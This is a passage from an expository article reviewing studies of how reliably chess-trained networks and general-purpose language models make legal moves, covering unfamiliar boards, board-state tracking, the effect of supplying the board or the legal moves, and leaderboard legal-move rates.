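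Some of the test boards came from real games but were of kinds the researchers had removed from the training data. Others were starting positions with the pieces behind the pawns shuffled, as in the variant Chess960. The strangest set gave White a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone black king, with White to move. Each set had about 1,000 boards.

| Test boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
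|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

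The network's legal-move rate fell much less than the quality of its moves. A 2026 version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, describes the network's grasp of the rules as robust and its strategy as more limited.

The boards with extra pieces also help test whether the network learned the imaginary "frozen queens" rule, which nothing in the filtered training data contradicted. A network that had learned never to move any of three queens would still play legally, but it might score worse on these puzzles, because usually only one move is good. On puzzles with unusual pieces, the network found Stockfish's move almost as often as on familiar ones. If it had learned not to move extra pieces, it would probably have missed many more. It seems to have treated a second or third queen as another queen, although no example had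 required it to.

On those puzzles the network made four illegal moves in 1,000, and all four moved a pinned piece. Marcus describes o3 making the same error with a pawn capture. But 342 of the boards had a pinned piece, so the network made this error on about 1 per cent of the boards where it was possible. A network can therefore make the kind of mistake Marcus describes occasionally while following the rule nearly every time.

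The shuffled starting positions are weaker evidence than they look. On 695 of the 959 Chess960 boards, the network moved the pawn on c2 or d2 two squares forward. The pawns stand in their usual places on all these boards, so a program that always wrote "d2d4" would score 100 per cent. The network's 34 illegal answers were not ordinary pawn advances, but may have been familiar moves from normal chess, such as bringing out a knight from g1 when another piece stood there.

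Whole games of Chess960 test more of the rules, and 99.4 per cent of the network's moves in those games were legal. The researchers also had it play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. In Horde, 97.2 per cent of its moves as Black and 94.7 per cent of its moves as White were legal.

The network broke the rules on nearly one in ten of the boards full of knights and rooks. Black had only a king, which cannot give check, so White was never in check and had no pinned pieces. The network must therefore have made more basic mistakes, such as moving a rook through a white knight or onto a square that another white piece occupied.

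Even in normal chess, 0.08 per cent of the model's moves were illegal when it played whole games against weak versions of Stockfish, despite its perfect score on familiar boards. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that promotions may explain this, because 0.29 per cent of the boards it faced were of a kind missing from its training. But at the error rates in the table, those boards would account for only about a tenth of the illegal moves. Most of the others must have come from boards that the researchers classed as familiar.

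The order in which the network's abilities appeared also suggests that it was learning something general. It first learned to choose a legal move on familiar puzzles, and soon afterwards on unfamiliar ones, without any training on them. It put nearly all its probability on legal moves only later. If it had been storing separate habits for each kind of board, we would not expect its performance on the unfamiliar kinds to improve so soon after its performance on the familiar ones.

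### General-purpose models and scattered pieces

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general-purpose models 1,500 positions as FEN strings and asked for the best move in each. Because they couldn't remove anything from these models' training data, the researchers built three sets of 500 positions that the models were likely to have met often, rarely or never:

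- **Common positions** each occur at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of games between strong players. They are all from well-known openings.
- **Unusual positions** come from playing ten random legal moves for each side. None is in the database, but most of the pieces are still on the board and the pawns look roughly as they do in an opening.
- **Random boards** have the two kings and up to ten other pieces for each side on random squares. The researchers discarded boards where the game was already over or where the player who had just moved was in check.

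The models had to give the move twice, once in ordinary notation and once as a starting square and a destination. The table gives the share of answers without a legal move, based on the squares for OpenAI's models and on ordinary notation for the other two.

| Model | Common positions | Unusual positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
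| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

On one random board, White was in check and had a pawn on b7, one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, which left White in check. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose a knight capture that also left White in check. GPT-4o answered "b7g7+", which would move the pawn sideways across the board. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning identified the check and got out of it legally, but its move lost the game.

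Some of these percentages include answers that were not chess moves, because Pleiss and colleagues counted every answer without a readable legal move as illegal. This matters most for Claude, whose answers they limited to 1,024 tokens (pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word). The prompt asked for only a short answer in a fixed format, but on 200 of the 500 random boards Claude started to reason in ordinary text and reached the limit. These cut-off answers make up more than half of the 360 counted as illegal, and they show a failure to follow the prompt, not the rules of chess. Without them, Claude's rate of illegal answers falls from 72.0 to 54.3 per cent. That isn't a reliable estimate either, because the remaining 300 boards may have been easier than average, but it is still about 25 times Claude's rate on common positions.

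The study also doesn't cover today's models. The researchers collected the answers from OpenAI's models in September and October 2025 and from the others in March 2026. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that newer models play far better than their predecessors. It estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. A model can't reach such a rating if it often breaks the rules in ordinary games, but the rating doesn't show whether it would follow them on a random board.

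### The argument that the rules never change

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves better evidence than the bad ones. Good moves may simply be harder to find on a strange board, for people as well as models. They argue that legality is different:

1. The same rules decide which moves are legal in every position.
2. Checking a move against them is a limited procedure, which needs neither strategy nor experience of similar positions.
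3. An agent that has learned the rules should therefore become slower on unfamiliar boards, but should not break the rules more often.
4. The models break the rules much more often on unfamiliar boards.
5. So the models do not reliably apply the rules outside familiar positions.

The conclusion is about how reliably the models apply the rules, and they may still have learned the rules in part. The conclusion is therefore narrower than Marcus's claim that language models do everything by mimicry.

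Step 3 is the weak point. A procedure can stay the same while the work it requires grows. The rules of multiplication are the same for two-digit and eight-digit numbers, but people who know them make more mistakes with the longer numbers. Pleiss and colleagues maintain that checking legality is no harder on their random boards, but their own breakdown of the results gives reason to doubt this.

The player to move was in check on 54 per cent of the random boards, compared with 3.4 per cent of the unusual positions and 0.4 per cent of the common ones. This was unintended. It happened because pieces scattered on an open board often attack a king, and the construction excluded such attacks for only one player. A player in check has few legal moves, so a move that would otherwise be legal is usually illegal. Depending on the model, boards with a check accounted for 57 to 97 per cent of the illegal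 moves on random boards.

The difference was largest for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. It made illegal moves on 21.9 per cent of the random boards with a check and 0.9 per cent of those without (two of 230). At these rates, if checks had been as rare on the random boards as in the unusual positions, it would have made illegal moves on about 1.6 per cent of the random boards instead of 12. So for this model, the experiment mainly showed a weakness in handling check. Marosi and Antal's small chess models also learned to respond to check partly separately from the other rules, and needed specific examples of it.

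Check explains only part of the failures by models that answered without much reasoning, because these models had trouble with unfamiliar boards in general. On boards without a check, GPT-4o's failure rate still rose from 32.7 per cent in the unusual positions to 51.7 per cent on the random boards, and GPT-3.5 failed on 87.8 per cent of the random boards.

### Time to think

Step 3 also assumes that the agent can take more time when it needs to. A model at its lowest reasoning setting mostly can't, because it has to answer almost immediately. Claude's attempts to reason before answering, which the token limit cut off, may have been a way of getting more time. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning is a fairer test of the prediction because it could decide how much to write.

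The model became slower as the positions became less familiar, using an average of about 3,400 tokens on common positions, 11,800 on unusual ones and 17,000 on random boards. On the common and unusual positions, it slowed down without making any illegal moves, as Pleiss and colleagues say an agent with the rules should. It did make illegal moves on the random boards, almost all of them when it was in check.

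The researchers draw a less favourable conclusion about reasoning, inferring that it mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. They used Stockfish to measure how much each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Moderate reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77 per cent on common positions, 85 per cent on unusual ones and 65 per cent on random boards. Per 1,000 tokens, the improvement was 22.5 per cent on common positions but only 3.8 per cent on random boards.

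That inference is doubtful. The total improvements on the three sets were fairly similar, and the figures per token differ mostly because GPT-5 wrote five times as much about the random boards. Someone who knows the rules would also spend longer on a board where nothing looks familiar. The share of illegal moves on random boards also fell from 65 to 12 per cent, and the model can hardly have memorised those positions. Even so, about 17,000 tokens is a lot of text for choosing one legal move.

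### What people do

Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment from Reingold and Sheridan's *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (2023) as support for the claim that people become slower but no less likely to follow the rules. Eighteen experts and 24 novices looked at six four-by-four boards, each with a king and two pieces that might be attacking it, and had to find the one board on which both pieces gave check. Half the time the pieces were shown as the usual chess symbols, and half the time as letters, which the players were less used to.

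| Group | Errors with symbols | Errors with letters | Time with symbols | Time with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.6% | 0.7% | 3.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Novices | 0.5% | 0.8% | 4.9 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

The players were slower with the letters but almost as accurate, as expected if the argument is right. However, their task was much easier than the models' task. The players had to consider three pieces at a time and recognise a check, while the models had to find a legal reply to one on a full board. The players also had 96 practice trials.

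More importantly, the experiment made the symbols unfamiliar, not the positions. Reingold and Sheridan write that letters change only how a position looks, while a random arrangement also makes most chess knowledge irrelevant. They describe older experiments in which experts remembered real positions far better than novices did, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were on random squares. Random positions are therefore harder for people to take in, but neither kind of experiment tested whether this leads them to make illegal moves.

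In an earlier study, Sheridan and Reingold asked players for a move on full boards, and one of the novices' 68 answers was illegal, but the positions were not random. Club players with enough time seem very unlikely to make illegal moves on half of the random boards, as the models did at their lowest settings. A rate of 1 or 2 per cent would be less surprising, and close to GPT-5's rate with moderate reasoning on boards without a check. Pleiss and colleagues recommend testing people on their boards, but have not done so.

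### Why the two studies differ

The lack of reasoning can't by itself explain why the general-purpose models did so much worse than the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained, because that network doesn't generate written reasoning either. It takes the board as input and outputs a move after a single pass through 16 layers. A network can therefore learn to move legally on many unfamiliar boards without writing out any reasoning first.

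The specialised network had practised this task on about 2.6 billion pairs of a board and a move, counting repeats. A general-purpose model trains mostly on other kinds of text, and much of the chess it sees is probably game records, not boards with moves. GPT-5 may have learned to apply the rules step by step but not in one go. This would explain why it needed reasoning on unfamiliar boards and the specialised network did not. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many FEN strings GPT-5 has seen, so this is a guess.

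The models also receive the board differently. The specialised network always gets it as 77 symbols, whereas a general-purpose model first splits the text into tokens. Pleiss and colleagues note that the string for a common opening may form familiar tokens while the string for a random board breaks into unfamiliar fragments. A model could then apply the right rules to a board it has misread. Pleiss and colleagues did not test this by presenting the boards in another format. Bhaskar and colleagues had a related problem when they built their own chess-playing language model. Its tokens represented the names of the squares inconsistently, so they gave each of the 64 squares its own token.

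The boards differ at least as much. Most of those that Mészáros and colleagues removed from training came from ordinary games and might look normal apart from a second queen. Pleiss and colleagues' random boards are unusual throughout, and more than half have a check. The specialised network fell to 90.2 per cent on the boards full of knights and rooks, even though these had no checks or pins, so it could do considerably worse on the random boards. Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing networks of this type on them, which would show how much of the difference comes from the boards.

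But the boards probably don't explain everything. In the unusual positions, where checks were rare, the models other than GPT-3.5 still failed to give a legal move 8 to 28 per cent of the time at their lowest settings. The specialised network failed less than 3 per cent of the time on unfamiliar boards from real games. The comparison is loose because the boards differed, but it suggests that training on boards matters too.

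The two studies are evidence that networks of this general kind can learn rules that extend beyond their examples. They also show that a general-purpose model could play well-known openings almost without error and still not apply the rules reliably in other positions, at least when it had to answer immediately.

### Small networks trained on puzzles

In *Generalization or Memorization?* (May 2026), Tang measured how much the legal-move rates of smaller chess-trained models depend on their training. Tang built KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter network that learned only from boards paired with the best move. One version trained on Lichess puzzles, another on games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, and a third on both. Tang tested them on 600 positions from puzzles in which the player can force checkmate within three moves. None of these positions was in the puzzle training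 set.

For comparison, Tang tested two general-purpose models, OpenLLaMA and RedPajama, and two versions of ChessGPT. Other researchers had made ChessGPT by training RedPajama further on chess games, puzzles and websites. All four models have about 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Chess training | Legal-move rate |
|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles | 13.3 million positions | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, Stockfish games | 54,681 positions | 28.3% |
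| KinGPT, both | 13.4 million positions | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | games, puzzles and chess websites | 83.7% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | games, puzzles and chess websites | 76.3% |
| RedPajama | none in particular | 19.3% |
| OpenLLaMA | none in particular | 5.5% |

The version trained on Stockfish's games seems to have failed to generalise the rules, which are the same in puzzles as in games, but a shortage of training data could explain much of the failure. This version had about 1/240 as many positions as the one trained on puzzles, and they came from only 1,050 games. It trained on each position thousands of times, which encourages a network to memorise. Toshniwal and colleagues' network had 15,000 games and still gave a legal square in only 74 per cent of tests. Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training data is a dominant factor in whether such models move legally, but the experiment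 can't separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount.

Tang argues more broadly that a high puzzle score is no evidence that a model understands chess, because a tiny network that can only answer puzzles outscored a language model trained to solve and explain them. Across 20 types of puzzle, the version of KinGPT trained on both sets found the best first move 70.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.6 per cent for the language model, C1-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Tang's warning about the test is fair, but it doesn't show that KinGPT lacks the rules, since a network could solve puzzles by recognising patterns and also have learned how the pieces move. Results on whole games or strange boards would help to decide this, but the study reports none for KinGPT.

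Another of Tang's tests avoids the objection that unfamiliar boards are simply harder. Tang gave the four larger models the same positions again, but added a line to the prompt with the number of moves to checkmate. RedPajama's legal-move rate fell from 19.3 to 3.1 per cent and ChessGPT-Chat's from 76.3 to 66.3 per cent, while OpenLLaMA's rose from 5.5 to 20.0 per cent. A model that worked out the legal moves from the board should not break the rules more often because the prompt says checkmate is near. These are small models by current standards, and RedPajama and OpenLLaMA made few legal moves even without the added line. ChessGPT-Base, which had the highest legal-move rate of the four, changed the least, from 83.7 to 81.0 per cent.

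## Knowing the rules and keeping track of the board

Pleiss and colleagues gave their models the whole position. A model that has to work out the position from a game record may make illegal moves even if it knows every rule, because it may be wrong about where the pieces are.

### Playing without sight of the board

People face the same problem in blindfold chess, where a player hears the opponent's moves, announces their own and never sees the board. Suppose someone is playing Black in this way, and the game has gone:

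1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6 dxc6 5. Nc3

On move 4, White's bishop took a knight on c6, and Black recaptured with the pawn from d7. The pawn from b7 could also have recaptured, and the player now misremembers the move as "bxc6", so they think there is still a pawn on d7. White's knight on f3 attacks the black pawn on e5, so the player decides to protect that pawn by moving the d7 pawn one square forward, and announces "d6".

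The player has applied the rule for pawns correctly, but the move is illegal because the pawn is no longer on d7. A FEN string would have prevented the mistake, because its entry for the seventh rank, "1pp2ppp", shows that d7 is empty. Someone who heard only the illegal move couldn't tell whether the player had forgotten a capture or didn't know how pawns move.

Strong players usually seem to play nearly as well blindfold. According to *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (2022), Chabris and Hearst compared grandmasters' games with and without sight of the board and found no statistically significant difference in errors, meaning bad moves rather than illegal ones. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) summarises research showing that chess masters, even those who can play many blindfold games at once, have no better general memory than the average person. They can, however,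 memorise a full chess position within seconds.

Grandmasters still occasionally lose track of the pieces. ClausMa's *Even Grandmasters Slip Up* describes a blindfold exhibition in which the grandmaster Pepe Cuenca forgot about a rook and lost it. His blunder was legal, but a player who forgets a rook could just as easily try to move a bishop through it, which is illegal.

The evidence on weaker players is limited. Say Chess' *Blindfold Survey Results* collected 165 replies from players in different rating ranges about how they visualise the board, but the survey was informal, and its author warns against drawing big conclusions.

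### A fixed number of layers for a game of any length

Othello-GPT and most general-purpose language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. The layers run in sequence, but each one processes all the moves in the record at once. An eight-layer transformer therefore has eight rounds of processing to work out the board, whether the game has lasted 5 moves or 150. A person following the game on a real board makes one update per move, so the number of steps grows with the length of the game.

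In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) studied what this limit rules out. One of their examples is a list of swaps among five balls. If someone swaps the balls in places 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 4 and 2, the ball that began in place 5 ends up in place 3. The order of the swaps matters, whereas a light switch is easier to track because its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

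The argument about chess has four steps:

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length.
2. Tracking five objects through any list of swaps is one of the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, which allows the circuit to get deeper as the input gets longer.
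3. Any list of swaps can be translated into chess moves that rearrange five pieces. A network that could track every sequence of chess moves could therefore solve the ball problem too.
4. If the two classes are different, which is a widely held conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track chess games of every length.

In the proof, the game can start from any board, and each move is written as its starting square and destination. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation, which names the piece, may make tracking the board easier.

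They also proved that the limit applies to two common kinds of state-space model, even though these networks process a sequence in order and update a running summary. In experiments on problems where the order of updates matters, transformers and state-space models needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A simple recurrent network, an older design that also updates a running summary, needed only one layer for any length.

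For any fixed length of game, a transformer with enough layers can keep track of the board, so the theorem doesn't show that a transformer must lose track in a game of ordinary length. The number of layers needed may grow slowly as games get longer. The network could combine moves 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement of the pieces, do the same for moves 3 and 4, and then combine the results. Eight rounds of this would cover 256 moves, and doubling the length of the game would add only one round. Special moves such as castling and promotion would complicate the method, and training might not find it.

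A model can also get around the limit by writing intermediate steps. It runs through all its layers again for each new piece of text, and can use what it has already written. If it writes the board after every move, it only has to apply one move to the latest board, which is no harder on move 150 than on move 5. The number of processing steps then grows with the length of the game, so the theorem no longer applies. But a mistake in one written board can carry over to all the later ones.

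### Tracking ten million games

*Chess-World-Model*, a 2026 benchmark by Benjamin Walker and Terry Lyons, tests state tracking separately from choosing moves. They trained networks on 10 million human games from Lichess to predict the full state of the game after every move. The state has 75 features: the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, four castling rights, two features for *en passant* and four for the move counters. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 are right.

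Walker and Lyons ran three tests of 10,000 games each. The first used new human games, which averaged about 69 moves, counting both players' moves. The second used games of random legal moves, which averaged about 328. The third used the random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. Every combination of starting square and destination in the random games also occurred in training, even when the position did not.

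They compared a transformer with three recent recurrent designs, called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. These can update their running summaries in more complex ways than the state-space models that Merrill and colleagues studied. The table gives the share of exact predictions:

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Human games | Random games, human length | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
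| Transformer | 1 | 3.1 million | 26.7% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| SLiCE | 1 | 3.1 million | 41.2% | 19.4% | 4.1% |
| Mamba-3 | 1 | 3.3 million | 52.0% | 26.5% | 5.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1 | 3.2 million | 49.5% | 23.7% | 5.1% |
| Transformer | 2 | 7.8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| SLiCE | 2 | 8.0 million | 96.6% | 74.7% | 33.2% |
| Mamba-3 | 2 | 8.7 million | 98.1% | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 2 | 7.7 million | 99.1% | 88.4% | 36.2% |
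| Transformer | 4 | 18.1 million | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| SLiCE | 4 | 18.6 million | 99.85% | 94.4% | 70.9% |
| Mamba-3 | 4 | 21.0 million | 99.94% | 97.5% | 68.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 4 | 16.9 million | 99.93% | 98.1% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 6 | 36.7 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 6 | 38.2 million | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 6 | 43.3 million | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
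| Gated DeltaNet | 6 | 35.1 million | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

On human games, the transformer was far behind the other designs with two layers but level with them at four. Memorised openings can't explain the high scores. About 17 per cent of the test positions came from move sequences that also occurred in training, but the largest networks were right at least 99.93 per cent of the time on the rest.

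On random games of the same length, increasing scale narrowed the gap but did not close it. The largest transformer made errors in 2.6 per cent of states in random games, compared with 0.04 per cent in human games. It tracked 77 per cent of the random games without an error, while the largest Mamba-3 network tracked 89 per cent.

No network was exact more than 81.1 per cent of the time on the full-length random games. That figure is too low for judging legal moves, because it includes the move counters, which don't affect how the pieces may move. Without the counters, the largest networks scored 92.0 per cent (Mamba-3), 87.4 (Gated DeltaNet), 84.6 (SLiCE) and 81.1 (the transformer). Gated DeltaNet comes last in the table mostly because of errors in the move counters, not in the positions of the pieces.

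How a network updates its summary also mattered. Replacing Mamba-3 with the older Mamba-2 lowered the score on the shorter random games by 3 to 13 percentage points, and a simplified SLiCE scored 5 to 22 points lower than the full version. These pairs also differed in their number of parameters. A simplified Gated DeltaNet with the same number of parameters as the full version did worse at the three smaller sizes but slightly better at the largest. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues proved in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* that a simplified type of state-space model with one layer and finite precision can't track certain systems in which the order of updates matters.

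These networks received the correct board after every training move. A model trained only to predict moves doesn't receive the board, so it may track the game less well than a network of the same size in this benchmark.

### Supplying the board

When testers give a model the current position, losing track of the board can't be the cause of an illegal move. If they also list the legal moves, the model doesn't need to know the rules. It only has to choose a move from the list and write it correctly.

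*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) made both comparisons on 1,000 positions from games between language models. In the blindfold test, a model received the game's previous moves as a conversation. In the other tests, it received a FEN string, with or without a list of the legal moves. The table gives the legal-move rates of eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. The first four answered without extended reasoning, though they could write a short explanation.

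| Model | Moves only | Board | Board and legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 71.6% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 68.4% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66.0% | 63.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.3% | 64.2% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, extended reasoning | 44.6% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, extended reasoning | 43.6% | 90.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended reasoning | 68.7% | 85.5% | 99.4% |
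| o3, extended reasoning | 86.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

When the four models with extended reasoning were given the board, their failures fell by between half and 85 per cent, so losing track of the board seems to have been their main problem. Their failures also came later in the game than their legal answers. DeepSeek-R1's legal answers came after an average of 72 turns of conversation and its illegal ones after 112. For o3 the averages were 88 and 129. This pattern would fit models that were rebuilding the board from the record and found it harder as the record grew. Liu and colleagues read some of the answers and found the models trying to rebuild the board.

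Some of these failures may have been unreadable answers rather than illegal moves. Liu and colleagues counted the two separately in complete games. There, 8.7 per cent of Doubao's answers were illegal moves when it was given the board, and 39.2 per cent were when it was given only the moves. For o3, the figures were 1.6 and 2.1 per cent, so the evidence that it lost track of the board is weaker.

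The four models without extended reasoning did no better with the board than without it. Liu and colleagues describe some of them as "lazy" in the blindfold test, because they often continued from the last move without reconstructing the position, and their illegal moves came no later in the game than their legal ones. But illegal moves were less common on boards with fewer pieces, which tend to occur later in the game, and this could hide a growing difficulty with tracking the position. These models may also have trouble using a FEN string. Adding the earlier moves in standard game notation improved results when the models had no list of legal moves, probably because that notation is more familiar from training.

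In another test, Liu and colleagues supplied the board and asked models to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. GPT-4.1 named the piece correctly in 98 per cent of 200 questions, but about 11 per cent of the moves it listed were illegal. It had more trouble with the moves, which also depend on the squares around the piece and on the safety of the king. For o3, 1.5 per cent of the listed moves were illegal.

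Models can also fail to notice that a position is illegal when they can see all of it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave models 500 illegal chess positions and told them to check each position and refuse to evaluate it if it broke the rules. The share they rejected ranged from 44.2 to 96.0 per cent across models. The models did not have to keep track of the board, so these failures must have come from errors in reading the position, checking it against the rules or following the instructions.

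### Supplying the legal moves

When given a list of legal moves, every model in the table improved to at least 89.8 per cent. The remaining errors are weak evidence about whether a model knows chess, since avoiding them only requires copying a move from the list. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) also gave models the complete list on every turn and still recorded illegal moves, with more in chess than in simpler games such as tic-tac-toe. A test that counts illegal moves may therefore include some errors unrelated to the board or the rules.

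If a model can see the board, taking away its list of legal moves shows how much it relied on that list. In *LLM Chess*, models could normally request both the board and the legal moves, but received no record of earlier moves. When the researchers supplied the board as a FEN string and removed the option to request legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score against a random opponent fell from 63.3 to 36.7 per cent, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 95.0 to 86.7 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Each score comes from only 30 games, so o4-mini's drop is equivalent to losing two or three more games. The scores measure game results rather than how often the models chose legal moves, although a model could lose a game by repeatedly giving invalid answers.

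The list of legal moves also matters when developers train a model by rewarding it for good moves. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned nothing meaningful about playing chess without the list, even with the board in the prompt. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a similar effect in tic-tac-toe, where removing the list cut a model's average reward from 0.75 to 0.45. Tracking the board is hardly a problem in tic-tac-toe, since any empty square is a legal move.

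### Asking for the board before the move

A tester can also ask a model to write out the board before it moves, then check the move against that board. In the blindfold example, "d6" is legal on the board the player remembers, so the forgotten capture must have caused the error. If a model writes out the board correctly and still makes an illegal move, the cause must be something other than a mistake about the board. However, writing out the board may help the model track it, which would change what the test measures.

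Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao to reconstruct the board from the moves in 100 positions. Both did badly, and many of their answers had the wrong number of moves. This fits the models' poor results in the blindfold test. But to find the cause of a particular illegal move, a tester would have to compare that move with the board the model reconstructed for that position.

Losing track of the board probably doesn't explain the illegal moves that Acher got from o3 after only four and six moves, because o3 usually coped with much longer games in Liu and colleagues' blindfold test. However, Acher chose moves to cause errors, and an unusual opening may be harder to track than an ordinary one of the same length.

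## How often general-purpose language models break game rules

The newest general-purpose models rarely make illegal moves in complete games of chess. In November 2026, a public leaderboard recorded a legal-move rate of 99.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 98.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 99.7 to 100 per cent for most settings of Google's Gemini 4 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2022, scored 47.8 per cent.

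### Complete games in 2026

The models on the leaderboard play against one another and against chess programs of known strength. Before each move, a model receives the FEN string, a text diagram of the board, the game record and the opponent's last move, but no list of legal moves. If it writes an illegal move, it is told so and gets one chance to try again. A second illegal move loses the game, much as under FIDE's laws. The legal-move rate counts first attempts only.

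| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Games | Legal-move rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 6 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | October 2026 | 36 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 211 | 83.5% |
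| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | 299 | 47.8% |

The differences between the newest models could easily be chance, because most of them have played few games. Gemini 4 Argon's perfect record at its high setting covers only six games. If it made 40 moves in each, a player with a true rate of legal moves of 98.8 per cent would match that record about one time in 20. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 98.0 per cent at its high setting comes from a single game. The gap between these models and the chat models of 2022 to 2024 is much too large to be chance.

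That gap may be larger than it looks, because a second illegal move ends the game, which keeps weak models' games short. With a legal-move rate of 86.9 per cent, a player would make its second illegal move after about 15 attempts on average. Many of GPT-4's recorded moves must therefore come from the opening, where positions are most familiar. Its rate would probably be lower if its games continued to a normal end.

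Models still play illegal moves, as the third premise of Marcus's argument states, but they now do so rarely. Even o3, the model that captured with a pinned pawn, made an illegal first attempt about once in 125 moves on the leaderboard. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, roughly one 40-move game in five would still include an illegal attempt. The best models' legal-move rates are similar to the novices' 98.5 per cent in Sheridan and Reingold's study, although the novices' figure reflects a single error.

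### The effect of extended reasoning

The leaderboard includes some models at several reasoning settings. The table compares each model's lowest listed setting with a higher one.

| Model | Little or no extended reasoning | More extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.2% (54 games) | 100% (22 games) |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.1% (59 games) | 99.7% (39 games) |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% (68 games) | 99.7% (62 games) |
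| GPT-5.5 | 93.1% (20 games) | 96.8% (55 games) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.4% (20 games) | 98.3% (18 games) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.1% (30 games) | 96.2% (17 games) |

If each row compares the same trained network at two settings, the network has learned the same things about chess at both. Many of the illegal moves at the low settings therefore break rules the model has learned, probably because it fails to apply them when it has to answer at once. Pleiss and colleagues' results with GPT-5 on unfamiliar boards fit this explanation.

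More reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5.5's rate was 98.0 per cent at its low reasoning setting, 97.6 at medium, 97.2 at high and 96.8 at the highest. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that more reasoning would remove the remaining errors.

### The case of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

The 2023 model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time without extended reasoning. It has a higher rating than every other model on the leaderboard that answers without extended reasoning, including several from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model from the same family, made legal moves only 47.8 per cent of the time, and its June 2023 version did so 75.6 per cent of the time.

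This is also the model that Acher tested against Stockfish in 2023.

One proposed reason is the format. Unlike a chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continues a text instead of replying to a message, so a tester can give it an unfinished game record and let it write the next move. This closely resembles the next-move prediction it would have done in training on any game records in its data. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 analysis by Nicholas Carlini as evidence that language models play much better when given the whole game record as well as the current position. They add that the quality of the earlier moves also matters, since a record full of weak moves leads a model to predict more weak moves.

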